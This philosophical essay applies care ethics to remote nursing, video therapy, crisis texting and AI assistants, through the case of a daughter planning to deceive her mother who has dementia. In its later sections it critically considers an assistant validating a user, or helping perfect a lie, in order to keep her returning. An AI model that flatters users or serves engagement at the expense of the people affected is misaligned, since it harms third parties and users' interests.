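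1. People learn through their bodies what it is like to need care, to receive it and to give it.
2. Nobody can enter another person's mind, so even a parent has to imagine what a child is going through and what would help.
3. People imagine this by drawing on their own bodily experience.
4. They can do the same for people they have never met.

What we learn in close care also helps us to care about strangers. In *Episode 6 Transcript*, an interview for the podcast *Careful Thinking*, Hamington told Robb that he chose the American reformer Jane Addams to show how this works in politics. Addams lived in a poor district of Chicago during a period of heavy immigration and tried to be a good neighbour, responding to whatever people there needed rather than arriving with a plan. She drew on this experience in her writing and her campaigns for international peace.

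Premise (3) is the hardest to accept. A donor who has never gone hungry for more than a day may imagine famine as a longer version of the hunger she knows. Noddings would call this projection. Rosenow and Hamington (2025), in *Caring Space-Time Travel Through Poetry*, treat the carer's body as a baseline for understanding other people's experiences, but they say that the best care comes after "humble inquiry" into those people's lives, and that knowledge has to balance empathy. This is a reasonable reply, but it gives the body a smaller role. The donor's own experience of hunger may help her grasp why the women in the drought district need to eat, but she would have to learn some other way that their mill has no fuel.

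Rosenow and Hamington also think people can train their imagination by reading. They discuss poems by Janice Harrington, who once worked in a nursing home. In one, the staff make their rounds at three in the morning, and the reader can almost hear the laundry carts and feel the cotton blankets. The staff think of one resident as "the dementia", which a reader may notice and resolve not to do. Some readers plausibly become more attentive, but Rosenow and Hamington support this with close reading and do not test how anybody behaves afterwards. Hamington told Robb that nobody becomes a better carer just by reading a poem, and that he meant habits that might help over time.

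Hamington has also criticised his own account of the bath. He told Robb that he had ignored his social class, and that he had time to wash his daughter's hair because he wasn't working two or three jobs. If people learn to care for strangers by caring for those close to them, work that keeps parents away from home may affect strangers as well. But Vicky Diaz, the nanny in Los Angeles, had plenty of practice in bodily care, even though she lacked the chance to give it to her own children.

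### Can you get your shoes on?

Hamington shows that the body matters to how people learn to care, but not that a carer has to be near the person she is caring for. A good test of this is the nurse Jeannette Pols describes in *Care at a Distance* (2012), who works in a call centre for people with heart failure. Swollen ankles can mean that a patient is retaining fluid, which can be fatal. The nurse can't see her patients' ankles, so she asks, "Can you get your shoes on okay?" She also chats about whether they have been out to the shops, because patients tend to make things sound better than they are.

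This nurse seems to be caring for her patients, though she is never in the room with them. Hamington could say that she relies on what she once learned at bedsides and still listens and reacts with her body. Both are probably true, but then his theory requires a carer to have a body and a history of close care, and she can have both without being near the patient now.

Perhaps not every carer needs her own history of close care either. A trainee who had never seen a swollen ankle could read the question about shoes from a list. Somebody had to learn from real patients that it was a good question, but it needn't have been the trainee. She might do worse with a man who says his shoes are no trouble because he has worn slippers all week. An experienced nurse would be more likely to wonder why, though a well-taught trainee might too.

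Even trainee nurses were fed, washed and held as babies, so they already have some of the bodily knowledge that Hamington describes. Comparing them with experienced nurses could show what years on a ward add, but not whether someone who had never received bodily care could learn to care from descriptions alone.

### Nurses at a distance

Pols studied several Dutch projects in which nurses used webcams, monitors and other devices to care for chronically ill people at home. For one project she made 16 home visits and interviewed 14 patients with incurable cancer. For another, on severe lung disease, she made 13 home visits and interviewed four nurses. She also spent six months on a project at a rehabilitation clinic and interviewed nine of its patients at home. She had no comparison group because she thought controlled trials were a poor fit for these projects while nurses and patients were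 still working out what the devices were for. Her study can therefore show how care at a distance works and some ways it fails, but not how often it succeeds or whether visits in person would have worked better.

Many nurses feared that they would stop noticing trouble if they cared for patients remotely. One spoke of a "sixth sense" and pointed out that a webcam can't smell dishes left lying about. Cancer patients answered daily questions about their symptoms and state of mind on a device called the white box, which alerted a nurse to worrying answers. It missed a thin woman of 76 who was in bed shivering with severe anaemia. The nurse found out only because she happened to phone about the device. She was shocked when she saw the woman at the hospital. The woman needed a blood transfusion instead of her planned chemotherapy.

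But the nurses also discovered needs that they had missed in person. Patients with heart failure should limit their salt, and one nurse was sure that some patients who would tell her they never ate it reported through the box that they ate it three or four days a week. She thought they were more honest because answering the box didn't embarrass them. Being near a patient can hide a need as well as reveal it, because patients want their nurse to think well of them. Patients also answered the box's questions every day, but saw the heart failure nurses only about once every three months.

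Webcams let carers notice other things. One social worker could see a patient's hunched shoulders and ask whether she had really left the house. Another told a woman with asthma that she looked ill enough to call the hospital. The hospital admitted her, and she said she might not otherwise have realised how bad she was. When the same social worker later told her that she looked very tired, the woman was annoyed, because she had been up with a sick child.

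Psychiatrists have tested this kind of perception more formally. *Telepsychiatry*, an article for clinicians, describes a few small trials comparing remote and in-person diagnosis. The diagnoses agreed in 69% to 82% of cases in one sample of children and adolescents, 76% in a general out-patient sample and 96% in another child sample. These figures are fairly reassuring, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often two psychiatrists would have agreed if both had met the patient in person. The trials also counted the in-person diagnosis as correct, so they could not have shown a case where distance helped, as it seems to have done with the salt. The article adds that studies of telephone assessment were too poor to support any conclusion.

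Noddings would also want to know whether the patients could tell that someone was caring for them. One man in Pols's study at first thought the white box was rubbish, so he gave it a wrong answer on purpose. A nurse telephoned half an hour later. He tried again a few weeks later, in case the nurses checked only new patients, and the telephone rang again. After that he could reasonably believe that there was a carer at the other end. Patients cared for the nurses in return. One liked the box because it let him report his symptoms without interrupting a busy nurse.

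A patient who feels cared for may still be in danger. One woman who sent in her measurements twice a day was furious when she had a heart attack anyway.

### Therapy by video

Psychotherapy gives better evidence about whether two people can form a relationship without meeting, because researchers have compared video and in-person therapy in randomised trials. They often measure the therapeutic alliance, which is roughly how well patient and therapist work together towards a shared goal. To do this, they use questionnaires about the bond between the two and whether they agree on the treatment's aims and tasks.

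*Psychiatric Treatment Conducted via Telemedicine Versus In-Person Modality in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, pooled 20 randomised trials of adult out-patients with post-traumatic stress, mood or anxiety disorders. Remote and in-person treatment were comparable in the alliance between patient and therapist, patient satisfaction and drop-out rates, and also in their effect on symptoms, which 17 of the trials measured. This is strong evidence that therapists can provide most of this treatment without being in the room. Telephone sessions may work less well than video, since patients have reported a weaker alliance by telephone. This fits what Pols's social workers said about being able to nod and be seen nodding.

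Other studies are less favourable to remote therapy. Mercadal, Coromina and Cabré (2025), in *Effectiveness and therapeutic alliance between face-to-face and online psychological interventions*, cite an earlier finding by Mercadal and Cabré that the alliance was good online, but not as good as face to face. *Therapeutic Alliance in Family-Based Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* compared families treated in person with families treated remotely, during a trial that the pandemic had forced online. The 49 mothers reported a much stronger bond in person, by 0.7 of a standard deviation, and much greater agreement on tasks and on goals, by about one standard deviation each. The adolescents also reported a stronger bond in person, but the fathers' and therapists' ratings did not differ significantly.

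The therapists' ratings may reflect a problem Noddings described in schools, where teachers cared deeply and pupils still complained that nobody cared. If therapists can't tell over a screen that the alliance has weakened, they have no reason to correct it. But there were only 20 therapist ratings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison was also not randomised, and families who began treatment during the pandemic may have been under more strain for other reasons.

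The two results may be compatible. An adult who has sought help for depression can explain what is wrong, but a girl with anorexia may not want treatment, and her therapist has to work with her parents too. Presence may well matter more when the person who needs help doesn't want to talk. These are also talking treatments, in which therapists would rarely touch their patients even in person, so we can't learn much from the trials about carers whose work normally involves touch.

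### A crisis line by text

We can also learn little about text from trials of video therapy, because people who are texting can neither see nor hear each other. On some crisis lines, a counsellor types replies to someone who may be thinking of suicide. Text has advantages here, since a boy can write from a bedroom where his parents would overhear a call, and he may type something he couldn't bring himself to say. The example of the salt-eating patients suggests that people can be franker when nobody is looking at them.

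But the counsellor can't hear that he is crying, and has to ask. If he stops replying, he may have fallen asleep, his mother may have come in, or he may be in danger, and the counsellor's screen looks the same in each case. On the telephone she might at least hear him breathing. He can also end the conversation more easily than he could leave a room, which may be why he dared to write.

It is hard to measure how much a text conversation with a counsellor helps. A service can ask people how they feel before and after, but acute distress often eases somewhat by itself, and people who broke off are the least likely to answer. Even if most users were grateful, the service would know little about those who left. It also couldn't decently leave a random half of its callers without a reply for comparison. People can clearly address and answer each other by text, but it is much less certain that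 a counsellor can perceive enough that way to keep someone safe.

### Strangers on the screen

Pols's research on webcam use among rehabilitation patients suggests that it is hard to begin a relationship at a distance, which matters to care ethicists. Patients who had spent weeks together in the clinic used their webcams to support each other afterwards. They gossiped, showed each other their families and even did the ironing while they talked. Patients who had never met mostly didn't want to use the webcam with each other. One woman who thought the project was meant for supporting others called a stranger, who said "I don't know you!" and cut her off. Another time a man appeared on her screen and just stared. Pols concludes that the webcam magnifies whatever relationship people already have, making friends feel closer and strangers more unfamiliar.

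Pols cites measurements by Sävenstedt and colleagues, who found that people on a video call about care spent 92% of the time looking at the screen, whereas people talking in the same room look at each other about half the time. That much attention is welcome from a friend but unnerving from a stranger who appears unannounced on a screen in the living room.

Yet many patients in the therapy trials presumably began as strangers to their therapists and still formed an alliance with them. They had asked for help, and both sides knew why they were talking. The lung patients, by contrast, had only an illness in common, and one said she did not want to hear about other people's ailments. So strangers may not need to meet in person first, provided they have a reason to talk. Two women in Pols's study found a reason when heavy snow kept them indoors. One called the other, whom she had never met, and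 they agreed to talk again, though not every day.

This is more encouraging for an aid worker who telephones a farmer about next year's seed than for a donor who wants a relationship with a family she picked from a leaflet. The farmer has something to discuss and can tell whether the aid worker has listened, whereas the family may have nothing to say to the donor except thank you.

On this evidence, people can address and answer each other well by video, and regular calls can sustain the habits of a relationship. Carers can also perceive many unstated needs at a distance if they know what to ask, though they will miss some that a visitor would notice. When a need calls for direct action, they have to rely on somebody who is there. The call-centre nurse in Pols's study depended on hospital nurses who met the patients. A nurse who visited people with lung disease said she would leave the job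 if she could work only at a distance.

Pols also quotes a homecare nurse who said you sometimes have to sit beside a person and put a hand on his shoulder. None of these studies measured what this adds, and perhaps a patient who can talk to someone he trusts will manage well enough without it. But a dying man who is too tired to talk or look at a screen may still feel someone holding his hand. A carer in another city can't hold his hand, though she can try to find someone who will.

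## Can an agent with no body care for the people it serves?

The call-centre nurse in Pols's study never met her patients, but she had a body and could have travelled to see them. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is never physically near anyone. It is a computer program built on a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text until it can reply fluently to whatever people type.

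Suppose Ruth learns one afternoon that her mother, Elsie, has dementia. At two in the morning she writes to an assistant that she can't stop crying and that Elsie refuses to leave her house. Ruth is thinking of moving her into a care home and telling her it is a two-week holiday, and she asks what to do first.

Ruth is near the assistant in one sense. She has addressed it as directly as the stranger at Noddings's door addressed the carer, and she can respond to its replies. Noddings thought letters could be part of caring, so the lack of a face-to-face meeting needn't exclude Ruth. Elsie is the distant stranger, even if she lives one street away from her daughter. The assistant has only Ruth's description of her, and she doesn't know about the conversation, although it may affect where she spends the rest of her life.

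### Can Ruth complete the relation?

Noddings's analysis begins with attention. Suppose the assistant replies that the first night can be very hard, then asks who else knows and what Elsie has said she wants. The reply fits what Ruth wrote, but it would also fit messages from many other daughters. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests that such replies follow a pattern. Ruth may be more angry than sad, because Elsie hid her symptoms for a year. A carer who attended to Ruth would find this out, or at least change course when Ruth told her. An assistant can also change course when a user corrects it, so its replies can show some of what Noddings looks for in attention, but they can't show whether anything has received Ruth in Noddings's sense.

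Motivational displacement is harder to find in the assistant. The mathematics teacher had to turn her energy from her own project to her pupil's needs, but the assistant has no project of its own to set aside. That doesn't rule out care, since a grandmother with nothing else to do can still care for a baby if its crying moves her. Noddings says the carer is "empathetically moved" to respond, and a kind reply is weak evidence of that when developers have trained the program to produce kind replies.

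The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* states flatly that language models have no emotions and don't care whether a user is suffering. Suppose researchers looked inside a model and found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever a user was grieving, and the model's replies became colder when they suppressed it. This would show that the model represents grief and that the representation affects what it writes, but not that the model feels anything. A confidence trickster also represents his victim's grief accurately and uses it when he writes to her, without caring about her.

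Such a finding could still bear on motivation. If the pattern consistently led the model to put Ruth's good ahead of other aims, such as keeping her talking, it would do some of what displacement does in a person. Noddings describes displacement mainly by its effect on the carer's energy and attention, and a defender of AI care might say that this effect is enough. But she also traces caring to memories of having given and received care, and an assistant was never looked after as a child.

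Noddings distinguishes caring from caregiving, which is a kind of work, and points out that some caregivers don't care. Her example is the nurse in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, who was supposed to care for her patients and clearly did not. The assistant can do some of a caregiver's work, such as explaining the diagnosis and helping Ruth plan her week, but it is less clear that it cares. Unlike the nurse, whose indifference made her cruel, the assistant may be gentle all night.

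If Ruth writes "thank you, that helped" and goes to bed, she seems to have completed the relation. But Noddings's definition requires her to *recognise* that the assistant cares for her. If the assistant doesn't care, she has no care to recognise, and her response can't complete the relation. In that case, she has received some help and may be mistaken about where it came from.

### The same reply with a different label

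Psychologists Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues examined Ruth's side of the exchange in nine studies with over 6,000 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to their department's announcement at Hebrew University, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them.

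In Study 1a by Rubin et al., as Zhao (2025) describes it in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, the experimenters told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a reply, but an AI wrote all the replies. Among 725 participants, those who believed their partner was human rated the reply's empathy about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who believed it was an AI. Zhao repeated the study with a different language model and found a gap of nearly half a standard deviation, though her sample was much smaller, with 272 people left after she excluded 76, mostly for failing an attention check.

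Zhao also separated three parts of empathy: understanding someone's feelings, sharing them and being motivated to help. The label clearly affected ratings of sharing and motivation, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues found this pattern in later studies but not in their first. It roughly matches the dispute about Noddings's steps, since people seem more willing to believe that a machine has understood what they said than that it has been moved by it.

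The most interesting participants for Noddings are those the experimenters deceived, who credited empathy to another participant who had written nothing. Their experience was the same as if a stranger had tried to comfort them. So a person can show every sign of having received care when the carer she has in mind doesn't exist, and high ratings can't establish that there was a carer. The lower ratings under the AI label can't establish that there wasn't one either, because participants who saw that label relied on what they already believed about machines.

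Both the label on a reply and its actual author affect how empathetic people find it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* independently varied who wrote a set of medical replies and who participants believed had written them. Replies from ChatGPT averaged 3.25 for empathy and replies from doctors 2.60, but participants also gave higher ratings to replies they thought a doctor had written. Neither effect depended on the other, so chatbot replies under a doctor's name received the highest ratings. These results suggest that a hospital could make patients feel more cared for by lying to them about who wrote the replies, which is a good reason not to define care by how the recipient feels.

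### When people know what they are talking to

Ruth knows she is writing to a machine, so studies that accurately label replies as human or AI are more relevant to her. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes earlier research in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate. The AI's better wording apparently offset the penalty for being labelled as AI.

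*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between empathy from a human and from an AI. In three of them, people imagined situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them. Participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, depending on the study, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

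AI's advantage was large when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but shrank to about a fifth of a point when the human replies were selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. It was about a quarter of a point for people's own experiences. Wenger and colleagues also found that AI replies did not reliably rate higher than good human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected the reader felt to whoever wrote them. Connection is closer to what Noddings means by completion than "feeling heard" is.

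Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. A nurse who answers a call at three in the morning gives up her sleep, but the assistant answers Ruth at two because it answers everybody at any hour. If Ruth takes its long, patient reply as a sign that she matters to someone, she is reading it as if the assistant had given something up too. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were human, or may not have considered what effort would mean for a machine.

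These participants always received the source they had picked, so the AI's high ratings could partly reflect the tastes of people who like AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned people to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people whose conversations they analysed, those who had chosen the AI and got it gave the best ratings. People who had wanted a human and got the AI rated it about the same as a human, except that they were slightly more satisfied. Another language model scored the AI's replies to these two groups as equally empathic, which suggests that the groups rated the AI differently because they responded differently to similar replies.

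The same words did more for people who were ready to accept them. Noddings might welcome this result, because she holds that the cared-for contributes to the relation. But it doesn't show that the agent contributed its share, since a placebo also works better on people who trust it.

Most participants in these experiments chose the AI, whereas most of Wenger's chose a human. Shi and colleagues think expecting a conversation may have made people worry more about a stranger's judgment. Neither team compared the AI with a brother or an old friend, the people Ruth might otherwise have woken.

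### What happens to the other relations

A single comforting reply may do Ruth nothing but good, but care ethicists would also ask how it affects her ties with other people. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) similarly applies care ethics to chatbots, examining how they alter people's connections, patterns of dependency and ability to find support.

Shi and colleagues found that after five minutes with an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the end, 31.9% said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, up from 25.4%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. The share choosing a human fell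 by about ten percentage points among people assigned to discuss personal topics and barely changed among those who discussed impersonal ones.

The comparison between topics makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the shift. But the researchers recorded only whom people said they would turn to. Not all of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who did may have been unusually willing to talk to a chatbot, although most of them still wanted a human at the end.

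Even a small shift could matter to someone like Ruth, who will need help with Elsie for years. If she tells the assistant everything and her brother nothing, he won't know she is struggling. He will also have less chance to learn to care for others. Noddings calls caregiving the "incubator" of caring because people often learn to care by doing the work, and he will do less of it if nobody rings him at night. Shi and colleagues recommend that an assistant encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people as well. It could suggest that Ruth ring her brother in the morning, and offer to help her work out what to say.

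### Does the reply need a motive?

Slote and Held both consider motives, but in different ways. Slote judges an act wrong if it exhibits a lack of fully developed empathic concern. He said that a man who cares little for the poor doesn't exhibit his lack of concern when he gives them a substantial sum. By the same reasoning, even if the assistant has no empathy at all, a reply that a warm and sensible person might have written doesn't exhibit a lack of concern, though a curt list of local care homes would.

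So developers can use Slote's criterion to work out what a good reply looks like, even if the assistant isn't the kind of thing that can do wrong. But this use of the criterion leaves out motive, as in the case of the indifferent donor.

Held requires a good motive as well as effective work. In her 2004 article, she adds that people engaged in caring must count as moral subjects, whom scientific description can't fully capture. She was arguing against reducing ethics to science and wasn't thinking of chatbots. Still, it is doubtful that a program counts as a moral subject if its makers can quickly change how it behaves. On Held's account, Ruth seems to be getting effective help from something that is not a carer.

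Held might look for the motive in the makers instead, as she could look for a government's motives in its officials and citizens. Some of the people who trained the assistant may have thought hard about frightened relatives and wanted to help them, while others wanted to sell subscriptions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that an AI's caring behaviour depends on its makers' choices, which creates a dilemma for any product that acts as a friend. If the company keeps reminding users of this, they may feel hurt that their friend doesn't really care about them, but without the reminders they may confide more than they otherwise would.

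Human care is contingent too, since Ruth's brother might have grown up selfish if their parents had raised him differently. But once he loves her, nobody can remove that love by updating him. The company that makes Ruth's assistant could change how it sounds next month, and she would have practically no say in the decision.

### The mother who never speaks to it

Elsie can't complete a relation with the assistant, because she doesn't know it has any part in her life. In Noddings's 1984 account, a chain leads to her through Ruth, but a chain only prepares a carer for someone who may arrive, and Elsie probably never will. Noddings's later account fits the case much better. The assistant is roughly like a donor, Elsie like a hungry child, and Ruth like the relief worker between them. If the assistant's reply helps Ruth care for her mother, it has done what Noddings wants caring-about to do,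 whether or not the assistant can care about anyone.

The assistant could also provide help that the recipient didn't ask for, like a foreign donor who pays for a dam nobody requested. Ruth has inferred that Elsie needs a care home, but Elsie has said she wants to stay in her house. Noddings would want the assistant to ask about this before helping with the plan. She would also want someone to follow through, but the assistant can't visit Elsie and will learn what happened only if Ruth comes back and tells it. It could invite Ruth to do so, though a company that profits from return visits would have a financial reason for the invitation.

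Slote's theory seems to imply that the assistant should lean towards Ruth, which is odd because Elsie stands to lose her home. The assistant has no family to support and doesn't suffer from compassion fatigue, so it lacks two of the reasons people have for doing less for strangers, but immediacy still counts. A kind person who read Ruth's message would probably feel for Ruth first, since she is crying now and Elsie appears mainly as the difficulty. By that measure, the holiday story looks merciful because it spares Ruth a terrible argument.

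Slote can answer that fully developed empathy takes in people who aren't present. A parent using induction might ask Ruth to imagine Elsie on the fifteenth day, with her suitcase packed, waiting for someone to drive her home. The assistant could usefully ask Ruth the same thing, which shows how much Slote's theory can offer here. But the question works by correcting for immediacy, which he wanted to defend. People may be unable to stop favoring whoever is in front of them, but developers have some choice about how far to reproduce that tendency, and it is hard to see why Elsie should count for less because her daughter is the one typing. The assistant owes Ruth an answer because she asked for help, but it doesn't owe her support against her mother.

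In the study with OpenAI, users whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, even after Shi and colleagues controlled for users' initial preferences. This is only a correlation, but if validation does increase that preference, a company that wants Ruth to return has a reason to let the assistant agree with her, and Elsie can't give the company a reason not to.

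Robinson would begin with the company. Ruth has told it the name, diagnosis and habits of her mother, Elsie, who never agreed to this. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, 2026) warns that companies collecting data in care settings capture people's vulnerability as well as information. So Elsie already has a relation with the company, and it owes her at least confidentiality, whether or not anything in its product cares for her. Under the dependency principle, the company would also have a reason to prevent serious harm to her if it could do so easily, even without that relation.

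Robinson would also consider how the AI was made. *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing* uses care ethics to draw attention to "upstream" harms in the making of AI that users rarely see. Ruth can't tell from a kind reply how the company treated the workers who helped to produce it. She is in a similar position to the mother who bought the cheap school shirt. Robinson's theory handles this problem better than the others do because she never assumed that an ethical question has to begin with the two people in a conversation.

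Held says that care for a frail old person should respect her autonomy when possible. In the early stages of dementia it often is possible, because many people can still say where they want to live and what frightens them. The reply should therefore encourage Ruth to talk to Elsie before deciding, and perhaps to find out whether a daily visitor would let Elsie stay at home longer. The reply might have to be different if Elsie kept leaving the gas on and could no longer follow the conversation.

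None of the experiments would detect a failure here. If the assistant wrote Ruth a tender message and then helped her perfect the holiday story, she might well feel heard, supported and better able to cope. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment and found that participants felt more able to cope after reading replies from language models than after reading replies from human experts, by 5.45 to 3.83 on average. That is a large and real benefit, but researchers who measure support this way ask only the person who received it, not the person the conversation was about.

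### Those who say that machines can't care

In *Care in an Era of New Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Richard Brons reviews in Ethics of Care's *A.I. doesn't care*, the French philosopher Vanessa Nurock allows that a machine can to some extent "take care of" people by reminding or monitoring them, but denies that it can "care about" them. She uses "care about" to mean heartfelt concern, which is neither Noddings's sense nor Tronto's. Her example is Meyko, a robot that reminds children to take their medicine. A child may take it to please Meyko, and so credit the robot with a parent's concern. Nurock doesn't accuse the robot of pretending, because it can't pretend. The perceived concern comes from the child's own readiness to see feeling in a face, which she thinks designers exploit.

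The argument is stronger for Meyko than for Ruth's assistant. Meyko says much the same thing to every child, whereas a reply to Ruth can take account of what she has just written. Ruth is also an adult who knows she is talking to an AI. Nurock could answer that better replies only make it easier to believe, mistakenly, that the assistant feels concern, and the participants who thought the AI had made an effort give her some support. But Ruth can avoid that mistake and still find the advice useful, as she might find comfort in a book by someone long dead.

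Another argument draws on the German philosopher Hegel, for whom people become fully themselves by recognizing one another as persons. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that patients can justifiably expect this mutual recognition from a clinician, that chatbots can't provide it, and that designers make things worse by having chatbots mimic it.

Care ethicists can't insist on full mutuality, since newborns and people in the last stages of dementia clearly receive care even though they don't recognise their carers as persons in Hegel's sense. But the argument requires only that the carer recognise the person receiving care. When a doctor tells Elsie her diagnosis, Elsie can reasonably expect that someone in the room understands what it is to receive such news. If a screen delivered it, she would have grounds to complain even if the wording were better. Ruth's case is different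 because she wasn't expecting a clinician and just wanted to talk to something at two in the morning.

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues also deny that AI systems care, writing that "they do not feel, they do not relate". They worry that people who come to accept that technology can care will lower their expectations, until a care home with few staff and many screens seems good enough. A defender of the assistant could rightly say that Ruth's alternative tonight is an empty kitchen, not a nurse. But whether she can ring a dementia nurse next year depends partly on what officials think people like her can manage with, and an official who has read that users feel more heard by machines may decide not to hire one.

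### Those who judge care by what it does

Revaluing Care's *Care Norms and Carebots* objects to critics' assumption that robots will always fall short of some standard of care, because that standard remains unclear. It cites Hamington, who describes good care as a set of behavioural norms that emerge within particular relationships, largely through humble inquiry, connection and response. If care consists in what a carer does, a machine might be able to provide it.

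Hamington is a surprising ally, since he also holds that people imagine one another's needs by drawing on their own bodies. An assistant has no body, but it has learned from the writing of people who did, much as a trainee in the call centre could learn the question about shoes from a list. Its questions to Ruth may be good because thousands of daughters wrote down what they wished someone had asked them. The assistant can therefore plausibly follow many norms of good care. It is less clear that those norms can emerge from a relationship with Ruth if she and the assistant talk only once, or if it keeps no record of her.

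A more serious worry is that behaviour can mislead. A confidence trickster who writes to a widow every day for a year, remembers her birthday and asks after her hip will satisfy most behavioural tests until he asks for money. We find him out when his interests conflict with hers. The assistant faces a similar test whenever the best thing for Ruth is to stop typing, go to bed and ring her brother in the morning. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues say that discouraging people from using such systems is often more caring. If an assistant reliably did this when it cost the company business, the behavioural view would gain some credibility, though one could still credit the company rather than the assistant.

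### Those who look to the makers

A company can at least answer for what it does, but *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully hold a chatbot responsible for bad advice, and that care involves responsibility, reciprocity and the possibility of repair. If a friend had encouraged Ruth to tell the holiday story and Elsie had been distraught, the friend could apologise, drive over and sit with them both. The assistant can produce an apology, but it can't do much to put things right. Nurock fears that responsibility will pass from the program to the company to the industry until nobody is responsible. She proposes that designers accept responsibility in advance, and ask at every stage whether a technology supports people's relationships or merely connects them to a network.

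Companies already claim to be doing something like this. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, refers to genuine care and to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. They call it "care-washing" when a company uses such words to disguise self-serving conduct. They don't show that Anthropic's constitution is an example, and by publishing it the company has at least given critics a standard to hold it to. They propose minimum standards with independent oversight. They also describe Civic AI, a project with Taiwan's Audrey Tang that uses Tronto's ethics of care to design systems that are attentive, responsive and accountable to the people they serve.

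Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, argues that the care community must help decide what "care" means when technology companies use the word. This is Narayan's question about who defines needs. A company, like the colonial official, can listen at length and then do what it had already planned. The people it consults are also more likely to be daughters like Ruth than people with dementia like Elsie, because daughters can more easily fill in a questionnaire and attend a meeting.

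Attributing the care to the developers fits Noddings's later theory fairly well. They will never meet Ruth, so they can't care for her in Noddings's sense, but they can care about people in her position and build something that helps them look after one another. They would then have to follow through, as donors do, and find out what happened to these people. They could read Ruth's conversations, but that would expose her and Elsie to even more strangers. It might be better to ask some families, with their permission, how things had gone six months later, and to speak to the parents as well as the children who had typed the questions. Elsie might not remember the conversation about the holiday, if anyone ever told her about it, but she could probably say whether she wanted to go home.
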